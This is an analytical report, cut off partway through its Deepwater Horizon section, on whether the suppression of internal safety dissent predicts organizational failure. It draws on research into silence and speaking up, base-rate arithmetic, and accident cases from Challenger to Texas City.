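# Internal dissent as a leading indicator of risk in safety-critical organizations

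## What internal dissent is, and what it would take for it to predict failure

Internal dissent means that a member of an organization disagrees, on safety grounds, with one of its decisions, plans or judgments of risk. An engineer who thinks a launch should wait is dissenting, and so is a nurse who doubts a dose, whether or not they say so. Dissent matters most in safety-critical organizations, which are those whose failures can kill people, such as airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and chemical works.

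Accident investigators often find that an employee had seen the danger beforehand. Regulators and safety researchers have therefore asked whether an organization's treatment of objections could serve as an early warning. Outside regulators and auditors can seldom check every technical judgment, but they may be able to learn what happens to the people who dispute one. Much the same is true for anyone assessing a company that develops advanced AI. The warning is useful only if assessors can observe it and if it occurs more often in organizations that later fail than in the many that do not.

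### Four states of dissent

The table below separates four situations by what happens inside the organization and by what an assessor outside it can usually see.

| State | Inside the organization | From outside |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Someone with authority hears the objection, examines it on its merits and answers with reasons or a change | An objection and a reply, if the organization keeps such records and shares them |
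| Overruled | Someone with authority hears the objection and sets it aside, with or without adequate examination | An objection on file, perhaps with no reasons beside it |
| Suppressed | Managers punish or block the objector, or the objector says nothing, expecting punishment or futility | Usually nothing |
| Absent | Nobody disagrees | Nothing |

Dissent can be resolved even when the objector loses the argument, as when a chief engineer hears a colleague out, goes through the calculation and explains why the launch will proceed. If the chief engineer simply orders the launch, the dissent is overruled. A tally of objections counts both cases the same way.

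Staff may stay silent because they agree or because dissent is suppressed. Morrison and Milliken warn in *Sounds of Silence* that even senior managers may mistake silence for consensus and success. An assessor who finds no concerns on file is in a worse position than those managers to tell the difference, with less access to informal conversations among staff.

A large number of reported concerns is ambiguous too. Suppose one plant has 100 hazards and wary staff who report a fifth of them, while another has 25 hazards and outspoken staff who report four fifths. Both log 20 concerns. If managers at the first plant then win their staff's trust and reporting rises to three fifths, its total triples to 60, though the plant is as dangerous as before. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, made the same point about the confidential system through which American pilots report incidents.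 Because filing is voluntary, changes in the number of reports don't reliably indicate changes in safety. Counts also don't show who received the objection. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, tested the idea that speaking up can help or hurt a unit's performance depending on whom it reaches.

Researchers use several easily confused terms for speaking up and for the conditions that favour it. Safety voice is the act of speaking up about a perceived hazard to prevent harm. In *Speaking up to prevent harm*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) reviewed 48 articles on safety voice and combined the definitions they found into one with three conditions: the speaker chooses to communicate explicitly, aims to improve a situation that seems unsafe, and addresses people of equal or higher status. Safety voice is narrower in subject than employee voice, which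 covers any suggestion for improving work, but people who aren't employees, such as hospital patients, can also exercise it. The concept is still loosely defined: in *Safety voice concept clean-up*, Paul, Pilbeam and Smallwood assessed 86 studies against a published standard for good definitions and found that even the most developed definitions fell well short.

Safety voice and dissent overlap, but each can occur without the other. A worker can report a loose railing without disagreeing with anyone, or disagree and keep quiet.

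Fisher College of Business describes psychological safety as the belief that "you won't be punished for a mistake or a dissenting opinion". It applies to any workplace and any topic. Safety climate is the staff's shared perception of how much priority safety has, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Speaking-up climate is the part of safety climate that concerns whether raising a concern is safe and worth the trouble. A team can score well on psychological safety because its members argue freely about budgets, yet still believe the maintenance schedule is not open to discussion.

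### Why objections might come before accidents

The case for dissent as a warning rests on the observation that many disasters develop slowly. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, examined public inquiries into three major disasters and found that problems had built up before the event that triggered each one. Institutional beliefs had become rigid, staff had broken regulations and neglected complaints from outsiders, and people had played down the emerging danger. Turner called this the incubation stage. He later analysed 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, lists how people missed warnings in those cases: they began from wrong assumptions, could not handle the information in complex situations, let violations pass because the rules were unclear,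 or were reluctant to fear the worst.

If a danger builds for months or years in front of the people who do the work, some of them will probably notice it, and some of those will object. How much dissent to expect depends on why the warning fails. Choo describes "epistemic blind spots", where the warning does not fit what people believe. An organization with a blind spot may produce little or no dissent, because most of the staff share the mistaken belief. In what Choo calls risk denial, people register the warning, often formally, and then discount it. At Barings, the merchant bank that collapsed in 1995, senior managers had seen an internal audit report recommending that one trader stop running both the trading desk and its back office, but they left the arrangement in place. Choo's remaining category, structural impediment, covers warnings that people recognise but cannot act on effectively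 because of rules and reporting lines. Denial and impediment ought to leave a trail of overruled or blocked objections.

There are also accidents that nobody could have objected to in advance. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory Choo summarises, argued that in some technologies separate small failures combine in ways no one can follow and spread too fast to stop. Nuclear and chemical plants are the standard examples. Where Perrow is right, staff have no specific foreknowledge of the accident to voice or suppress.

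Turner's evidence has a different gap because it comes from inquiries, which begin after disasters. It includes no organizations in which complaints went unheeded, rules slipped and no disaster followed. Turner could establish that incubation precedes disasters, but not how often a similar build-up ends harmlessly.

The sociologist Ron Westrum studied information flow, meaning how information gets from the people who have it to the people who need it. Westrum (2016), in *Getting information flow*, distinguishes three kinds of culture: pathological, centred on power; bureaucratic, centred on rules and departmental territory; and generative, centred on the mission. In the version of the typology printed in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, pathological organizations "shoot" messengers, bureaucratic ones neglect them and generative ones train them. After a failure, people in a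 pathological organization look for a scapegoat, while those in a generative one hold an inquiry. The typology implies that pathological cultures suppress dissent, bureaucratic ones overrule it or lose track of it, and generative ones resolve more of it. An assessor who could place an organization in the typology would therefore know something about how to interpret an absence of dissent there. But support for the typology comes mostly from case histories, and few studies have tested it systematically against safety outcomes.

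Turner and Westrum both treat the problem largely as information failing to reach the people who need it. Dekker and Nyce (2014) think that safety science portrays organizations as too harmonious and underplays power, which they see in everything to do with safety. Their objection affects what an assessor can infer from an overruled concern, because the manager who set it aside may have understood it and had other interests to serve. In that case, a better reporting form would change little.

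### Why people stay silent

Staff do not reliably voice what they know, so an assessor with access to their recorded concerns cannot rely on those alone. Noort and colleagues calculated that the average level of speaking up on safety was 44% across the 24 studies that gave a figure. The number is rough because it combines observed behaviour with questionnaire scores that they converted into percentages. It may also be too high because, as they point out, people answering an anonymous survey face no social risk in claiming to have spoken up and feel some moral pressure to claim it.

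Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that withholding bad news is a collective phenomenon that individual timidity alone cannot explain. They traced it to top managers' fear of negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and to many managers' unspoken beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Staff pick up these attitudes and conclude together that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. That conclusion can go beyond the evidence. In an example from *Sounds of Silence*, someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion, colleagues connect the two events, and the story spreads. Dissent can therefore be suppressed without anyone being punished, and an assessor who looks only for proven retaliation will miss this.

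Interviews support both fear and futility as reasons for silence. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited through part-time MBA classes, and 34 of them had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. When asked why, 30% of the sample mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% damage to relationships, 25% futility and 22.5% retaliation. Retaliation, the reason that whistleblower laws address, was the least common of these four. In 26 of the 34 cases, the respondent gave some evidence that colleagues also knew of the issue and were keeping quiet. A confidential question put to several people therefore has a fair chance of reaching someone who knows about a suppressed concern. But most of the respondents' examples concerned incompetent colleagues, poor processes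 and pay, in industries such as finance and consulting, and employees might be more or less willing to speak up about a hazard to life.

Some silence involves no conscious fear. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used interviews and surveys to study taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They developed measures for five: that criticizing a practice will offend the person who owns it, that one needs solid data or a solution before speaking, that one should not go over the boss's head, that one should not embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms careers. These beliefs were widespread and helped explain silence that other known factors did not. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they observe that people sometimes feel that speaking up would be inappropriate, rather than feeling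 sharp fear. Someone who follows such a rule might truthfully answer "no" to a survey question about fear of reprisal.

The concerns missing from the record are unlikely to be a random sample. James Detert's later research, described in *The Courage to Be Candid* (MIT Sloan Management Review), found that the more courage people think an act requires, the less often anyone does it. A record of voiced concerns may therefore over-represent those that were easiest to raise.

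Employees with concerns can also leave, whether or not they speak up first. Noort and colleagues trace the study of employee voice to the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 work, which asked how people dissatisfied with a declining organization choose between exit, voice and loyalty. One of Milliken's respondents, at an internet consulting firm, recalled that everybody knew of a problem, nobody spoke up and many people quit. Departures are easier to see from outside than unspoken objections, but they are an imperfect substitute measure because people also leave for better pay or a shorter commute. Once the worried employees have gone, those who remain may sincerely agree with one another.

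### The arithmetic of a warning sign

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the failure it is used to predict. A lagging indicator, such as a count of deaths, records failures that have already happened. Suppressed dissent is a candidate leading indicator, and how well it predicts failure depends on three quantities. The hit rate is the share of failing organizations that show the sign. The false-alarm rate is the share of organizations that don't fail but still show it, out of all those that don't fail. The base rate is how common failure is among comparable organizations.

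Suppose that 5 of 100 organizations will fail in the coming years, and that suppressed dissent is present in 80% of those 5 and in 30% of the other 95. Suppose also, for now, that an assessor can detect it perfectly.

| Invented figures | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed dissent present | 4 | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| Suppressed dissent not present | 1 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

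Before checking for the flag, the assessor would put any organization's chance of failure at 5%. With the flag, the chance is 4 in 32.5, or about 12%. Without it, the chance is 1 in 67.5, or about 1.5%. A flagged organization is about eight times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, but nearly nine out of ten flagged organizations will not fail, so a newspaper that predicted disaster at each one would usually be wrong. An inspectorate able to visit a third of the organizations would still reach four of the five future failures by following the flag, compared with one or two by visiting at random.

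The odds of failure after seeing the sign equal the prior odds multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the odds of 5 to 95 grow by a factor of 80/30, to about 13 to 95. For the sign to mean an even chance of failure, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 30% to about 4%. If only one organization in a thousand failed, the same sign would raise the estimated chance of failure from 0.1% to less than 0.3%.

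Perfect detection was a generous assumption. Suppose instead that the assessor sees only whether an organization is quiet. All the organizations with suppressed dissent are quiet, and so are half of the rest, because nobody there disagrees. The quiet group contains 4.5 future failures among about 66 organizations, so a quiet organization's chance of failure is just under 7%, compared with a base rate of 5%. The sign loses most of its predictive value only because the assessor cannot tell suppressed dissent from an absence of dissent.

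Evidence on dissent therefore has to show whether dissent comes before failure, whether it distinguishes failing organizations from others, and whether it adds to what an assessor already knows.

Measuring dissent before an accident, and dating the measurement, avoids two problems with looking for it afterward. Investigators who search the files after an accident already know which warnings to look for, and Tamuz notes that it can be difficult to decide whether a condition that preceded an accident was a precursor or a coincidence. Accidents can also silence people when managers look for someone to blame.

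Telling failing organizations from others requires data on organizations that did not fail, because a collection of disasters can supply a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate. The interviews by Milliken and colleagues suggest that the false-alarm rate could be very high if the sign is only that someone has withheld a concern. Of the 40 ordinary employees interviewed, 34 had done so, and at that rate nearly every organization of any size would show the sign. A useful measure would have to capture how much dissent is suppressed, how serious the concerns are, or how the organization compares with its peers.

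Dissent may add little to existing knowledge if objections cluster in plants where inspectors have already recorded overdue repairs and broken rules. Testing this requires comparing organizations that have similar inspection records but differ in whether they suppress dissent. Studies of safety voice rarely make that comparison. The 50 studies reviewed by Noort and colleagues identified 256 factors that encourage or discourage speaking up, but only 15 of the studies reported the consequences of speaking up, and some of those consequences were the speakers' own bad experiences.

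## What accident investigations found about ignored warnings

The most detailed evidence that dissent comes before failure is in accident inquiries. Investigators can read internal files and question witnesses under oath, so they can often establish who objected, how they raised the objection, and what response they got.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had argued the evening before against launching. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the argument in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* (1986) from the testimony of people on both sides.

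On the afternoon of 27 January, Robert Ebeling of Thiokol heard how cold the next morning would be and called a meeting of engineers in Utah. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at about 53°F by Thiokol's calculation, and soot had blown past some of them. The forecast for the planned launch time was now 26°F. Thiokol's staff raised their concern with the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, in a teleconference at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. In a second teleconference, starting at 8:45, the engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rubber and slow the sealing, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

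George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, disputed the reading of the data and complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the sketches and photographs again, but gave up when they saw the managers were no longer listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch. When the conference resumed at about 11 p.m., a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

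Managers heard the objection and overruled it, and their superiors learned almost nothing about it. At 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about rough weather in the booster recovery area but did not mention the argument that had just ended. He later testified that it was a matter for a lower level of management, which had settled it. Marshall's director heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had had a concern and that it was resolved. The readiness papers for the flight, several inches thick, did not mention the O-ring problem, so an outside assessor reading them on launch day would have found no dissent.

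The engineers' case had weaknesses. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when Marshall asked him to. Soot had also blown past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so the problem was not limited to cold weather. Boisjoly answered that an earlier cold launch had left much more soot, but he had no further data. He also accepted that managers may listen to an engineer and then decide otherwise.

He and Lund both found the burden of proof abnormal. Thiokol usually had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail. Lund testified that he recognised the switch only several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out at the hearing that nobody could have proved this, because five of the seals held even on Challenger's last flight.

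### Normalization of deviance

NASA and Thiokol had known about damage to the seals for years. According to the Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, they did not see at first that the joint was badly designed, did not fix it once they knew, and eventually considered the danger tolerable. In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded a backup ring, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row, and the most senior launch officials did not know.

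The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* uses the book as its guide to the teleconference. Vaughan concluded that the managers had broken no rules that night. They had followed the organization's ordinary procedures for settling a technical disagreement, but the organization had gradually come to regard seal damage as normal. After each flight that returned with damaged seals, it accepted a wider range of damage, which became the baseline for the next decision. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Mulloy's testimony fits her account well, since he maintained that the launch had violated no criterion and had needed no waiver.

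Feynman described the engineering side of the same process in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Tests had suggested that a ring would fail only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode. Any erosion meant that nobody fully understood the joint, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

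Normalization affects potential dissenters as well as managers. Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying under what he called normal circumstances, and one of the charts he presented that evening gave the reasons for continuing to fly. He objected when the cold took the flight outside previous experience. If engineers get used to a hazard as quickly as their managers do, objections could decrease while the danger grows. If Vaughan is right, a compliance audit would also have missed the problem, because NASA had largely followed its own launch procedures.

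### Engineers' and managers' estimates

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that a shuttle flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and crew, which ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. The range safety officer had looked up the history of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket to just below 1 in 100.

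The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two flights, or about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Challenger perhaps should not count as a test of the risk estimates, since Feynman asked for them after the accident. Of the 110 flights that followed, one was lost, Columbia in 2003. If each of those flights had carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing at least one shuttle would have been about 0.1%. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 67%. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, so the later flights may have been safer than the ones the engineers had in mind, but the record is still far closer to the engineers' figure of 1 in 100.

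But the engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, estimated the engines' failure probability at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's managers again put it at 1 in 100,000. The estimates varied with employer as well as rank.

An assessor could measure such a gap before any accident by separately asking people at several levels of the organization the same question. Nobody would have to volunteer an objection, although they would still have to answer frankly. A wide gap between their answers would show only that somebody is badly wrong, and the assessor would need historical data or testing to find out who.

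### Columbia and Titan

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers who studied film of the impact wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they made three separate requests and that managers let none of them go ahead. One engineer wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong but never sent it. Managers wanted a formal requirement for the images, but the engineers needed the images to find out how bad the damage was. The board noted that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch 17 years earlier.

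In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalls that he, Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer concluded after a long study of the Columbia accident that culture and team dynamics had made it hard for technical experts to express dissent, and that leaders had played down an ambiguous threat. The engineers did not know that the wing was fatally damaged and mostly asked for information, so a count of formal objections would probably have missed their concerns.

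OceanGate built a submersible called Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told the chief executive, Stockton Rush, that the vessel was unsafe, and OceanGate fired him in 2018. Titan imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and four others. The U.S. Coast Guard called the deaths preventable in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that Coast Guard investigators documented repeated cases in which OceanGate dismissed or threatened staff for questioning safety. Former employees described the same pattern at a public hearing, according to Michigan Public (2025). Lochridge testified there that it was "inevitable something was going to happen, and it was just when".

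People who testify after a disaster may remember their warnings as firmer than they were. Lochridge's dismissal is better evidence because it happened years before the implosion. But Titan reached the Titanic several times in those years, so anyone judging his warning by Titan's record in 2022 would have considered it a false alarm.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that ran beneath the approach to runway 33. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the warnings back twelve years in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

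In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same place. A working group of controllers from the airport's tower then proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the runway. One member told investigators that the proposal went to the tower's manager but no formal reply came back. Another remembered hearing that the route had to stay because of security or the continuity of government. Members raised the idea again in later years. The NTSB found no written record of any of these requests or of any reply.

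In 2022 the group made a more modest request. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the towers, to mark three "hotspots" of collision risk on the helicopter chart, including the stretch of Route 4 where the aircraft later collided. The same package proposed changes to helicopter zones, mainly to reduce noise. The FAA adopted the zone changes but left out the hotspots, saying that the term applied to ground movements and did not fit the specification for such charts. This time the controllers got a reason, but it did not address whether aircraft might collide there. The NTSB also reported in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that helicopter operators had raised concerns and the FAA had not acted on them.

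The controllers don't seem to have been afraid to speak up. Between January 2011 and August 2023, the FAA's voluntary program received 520 safety reports about the airport, and controllers told investigators they felt comfortable filing them. Tower staff might well have scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to raise concerns. Some staff elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organization feared retaliation, and one safety specialist refused to talk to investigators until her retirement was final.

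There was little sign of dissent on the Army's side before the accident. At the helicopter unit, investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in which pilots felt comfortable raising safety concerns. Yet the brigade's pilots had submitted no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision, and no near-miss reports about other aircraft. The NTSB could not establish why, but noted that pilots in research on the subject commonly cite effort, fear and futility. The interviews suggest that the pilots instead saw little to object to. They generally believed that a helicopter at or below Route 4's maximum altitude of 200 feet would be clear of aircraft landing on runway 33, a blind spot in Choo's terms. Flight data could have shown that helicopters often flew above the limit, but the Army had no program for collecting it.

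### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew recovered four of them and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing over whether the astronauts could safely return in it. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. NASA published its investigation report in February 2026 and classified the flight as its most serious type of mishap, although nobody had been hurt.

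The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes their finding that some managers at NASA and Boeing presented data so optimistically that it "discouraged dissenting views". One interviewee compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Others felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Roulette's news agency coverage of the report describes yelling matches between officials. According to Aerospace America, the investigators believed that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had sometimes overridden technical concerns. NASA already had a formal process for dissenting opinions at the time.

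The cautious side still won the argument. During the empty capsule's descent, another thruster failed, leaving only one to control movement about that axis. The investigators concluded that if that one had failed too, any crew on board would have died. People with doubts about Starliner had a miserable time, but the organization made the safer choice. The investigation is one of the few detailed studies of how an organization treated dissent in an episode that killed nobody. However, the interviews took place in 2025 at the earliest, when everyone knew how the capsule had performed.

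### How much warning the objections gave

The four fatal cases differ greatly in the time between objection and accident.

| Accident | Objection or request | Time before the accident | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers advise against a cold launch | Less than a day | Managers reverse the advice |
| Columbia, 2003 | Engineers ask for pictures of the wing | About two weeks | Managers do not obtain them |
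| Titan, 2023 | Director of marine operations calls the vessel unsafe | At least five years | Company fires him |
| Washington, 2025 | Controllers propose moving a helicopter route | More than eleven years | No recorded answer |

For Challenger, the interval between warning and accident depends on which warning one counts from, since Thiokol engineers testing the seals had recorded growing concern in writing during 1985. An objection raised on the eve of a launch comes too late for any outside assessor to act on. One that has stood for a decade leaves time to act, but it doesn't indicate which year the accident will happen, and after enough years without an accident it starts to look mistaken.

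### What inquiries leave out

Famous accidents are a biased sample of accidents, because a disaster makes a better story if an engineer saw it coming. Reviews that pool many cases reduce this bias a little. Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2021) analysed 74 published case studies of institutional failure, covering both accidents and ethical scandals. They separated causal culture, the shared habits that create a problem, from corrective culture, the habits that determine whether people fix it once they can see it. In most cases, somebody had a chance to correct the problem but did not take appropriate action. Managers' failure to listen to warnings preceded loss of life more often than it preceded other kinds of harm.

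That last result is more useful than another vivid case because it compares one group of failures with another. But all 74 studies are of institutions that failed, so they cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The Challenger testimony hints that disagreements between engineers and managers were common. Hardy told the Commission that the teleconference was much like discussions on many earlier readiness issues. He had an interest in making it sound ordinary, but Boisjoly, who had none, testified that managers at companies where he had worked overrode engineers from time to time. The six flights that Mulloy allowed on waivers all landed safely, so an inspector who treated each waiver as a sign of imminent disaster would have raised six false alarms before a correct one.

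Inquiries are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with accounts of obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups of readers different endings to the war and told another group none, then asked all of them how likely each ending had been. Readers who were told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than readers who were told none.

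Investigators reading an old memo already know the outcome, as Fischhoff's informed readers did. The Commission judged it "highly unlikely" that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Marshall's director agreed that he would have objected, but he said so after hearing a week of testimony about the seals. After the 5:45 telephone call, one Marshall manager believed that Thiokol was recommending a delay, while another had heard only questions that needed looking into. An objection that reads like a plain refusal in the final report may have sounded like another technical question at the time.

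### Artemis II

To correct for these biases, we need cases in which an organization went ahead despite a serious safety objection and nobody was harmed. Such cases are seldom investigated, but the dispute over the heat shield of NASA's Orion spacecraft was public. On Orion's first trip around the Moon, which was uncrewed, the shield lost charred material in more than 100 places, in some to a depth of over an inch. Engineers concluded that the shield material was not permeable enough to let gas escape during re-entry, so the gas built up inside and cracked the shield. NASA decided to keep the same kind of shield for Artemis II, the first flight with astronauts, and to bring the capsule down more steeply so that it would spend less time in the conditions that caused the cracking.

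Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* names Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, as the most notable of the experts who had doubts. Camarda no longer worked for NASA, so this was not strictly internal dissent. New Space Economy reports that in January 2026 the agency's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited him to a several-hour briefing with engineers, program leaders and reporters. The engineers presented their analysis, including what would happen to the capsule if large sections of the shield failed. Isaacman then declared "full confidence" in the plan, and on 10 April the crew splashed down safely.

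The safe return is weak evidence about who was right. Suppose NASA's engineers put the chance of a fatal failure at 1 in 1,000 and a critic put it at 1 in 20. A safe landing was then 99.9% likely by NASA's estimate and 95% likely by the critic's. Someone who found the two estimates equally credible before the flight should afterwards give NASA's only about a 51% chance of being the right one. Feynman made the same point about the shuttle's O-rings when he wrote that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

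The condition of the shield after landing is better evidence. Inspectors found about nine places where char had come away, according to Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). The steeper descent reduced the cracking, as NASA's explanation of it had implied. The critics also had some basis for their unease about the material, since NASA is switching to a more permeable version for later missions. The steeper descent had also shortened the range within which the capsule could land, from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles.

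### Judging a concern before the outcome is known

Defenders of dissent as a warning sign can reasonably reply to the problem of hindsight that the quality of a decision does not depend on how it turned out. An assessor can examine what an objector said and what the organization did about it before the outcome is known.

Several of the faults in these cases were visible, at least to insiders, before anyone died. Lund could have noticed that evening that Thiokol had begun trying to prove the boosters unsafe. Mulloy could have told Aldrich about the engineers' opposition that night. Columbia's managers could have sought pictures that would have settled much of the argument. Anyone at the FAA who read the reason for leaving the hotspots off the chart could see that it did not address collisions, and OceanGate's staff knew that the company had fired the man who questioned the vessel. Before Artemis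 II, by contrast, NASA had offered a physical explanation for the damage, changed the flight to account for it and discussed the analysis with a prominent critic present. Under this report's definition, that is resolved dissent even if the critic was not convinced.

These judgments may fit the outcomes too neatly because the people who made them already knew how each case ended. Starliner fits less well, since NASA handled dissent badly and still made the cautious decision. In a fairer test, reviewers would read the records of many past decisions, including plenty that ended well, with everything after each decision removed. They would rate how the organization had treated each concern before anyone compared their ratings with the outcomes.

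Such a test would depend heavily on which records the reviewers received. The formal readiness papers for Challenger would have given them no O-ring concerns to rate, but notes of the teleconference would have given them many. For the Army helicopter unit, they would have needed flight data because its pilots had recorded no concerns.

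## Workforce surveys in hazardous industries

Answers to a staff survey taken shortly before a disaster are free of the hindsight that affects accident inquiries, but hindsight can still influence which surveys become famous and which answers people quote. Researchers have therefore also compared survey scores with incidents across dozens of sites. Most of those sites never had a major accident, so the comparisons can test whether sites with poor scores do worse than the others.

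### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Operators restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid escaped and ignited. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a survey that consultants from the Telos Group had reported on two months before the explosion. They had questioned 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 in late 2004. The plant manager, Don Parus, commissioned the survey after a fatal accident in September 2004, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*.

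The consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". They told managers they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people closest to the equipment. They blamed most accidents on production pressure, time pressure and understaffing, and many employees felt that the company had blamed them when they got hurt. ISHN reports that workers ranked making money as management's highest priority and people as its lowest.

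Most of this concerned equipment, staffing and money, but some concerned dissent. Employees told many stories of pointing out dangerous conditions to their leaders, who left the hazards in place because "the unit cannot come down now". Staff probably kept other objections to themselves, since a safety plan the refinery drew up in March 2005 listed as a key risk that they were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences".

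The refinery's leaders accepted the findings and presented them to two senior BP executives in February. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, Parus summarised the survey for the plant's supervisors and added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Those rates measure personal safety, such as falls and cuts, but the refinery's worst problems were in process safety, the control of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

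An assessor with access to BP's files would have worried about Texas City even without the survey. Releases of hazardous material had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and the site had completed only a third of the corrective actions from its process safety investigations. The March plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months", which was close to what the site's history implied. The site had lost 23 workers in 30 years. If those deaths had occurred one at a time, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would have been about two in three. The survey added an explanation of why the plant was dangerous, and evidence that the people running it expected something much worse than a single death.

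The survey doesn't seem to have exposed the practice that led to the explosion. In more than three-quarters of startups over the previous five years, operators had let the liquid in a tower at the plant rise above the range of its gauge, and they had not reported it. If they had come to regard this as normal, as Vaughan found that NASA had with damaged seals, a questionnaire could record their general fear and still miss this hazard.

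### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. BP operated the well, while Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew. Before the blowout, Transocean had had four fatal incidents and had commissioned a review of its safety culture. Lloyd's Register carried out the review, according to Energy Voice. The reviewers were on the rig from 12 to 16 March, five weeks before the blowout, and interviewed at least 40 Transocean workers, according to a New York Times report relayed by the law firm Parker Waichman. In the chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the presidential commission on the spill says the wider review included hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs.

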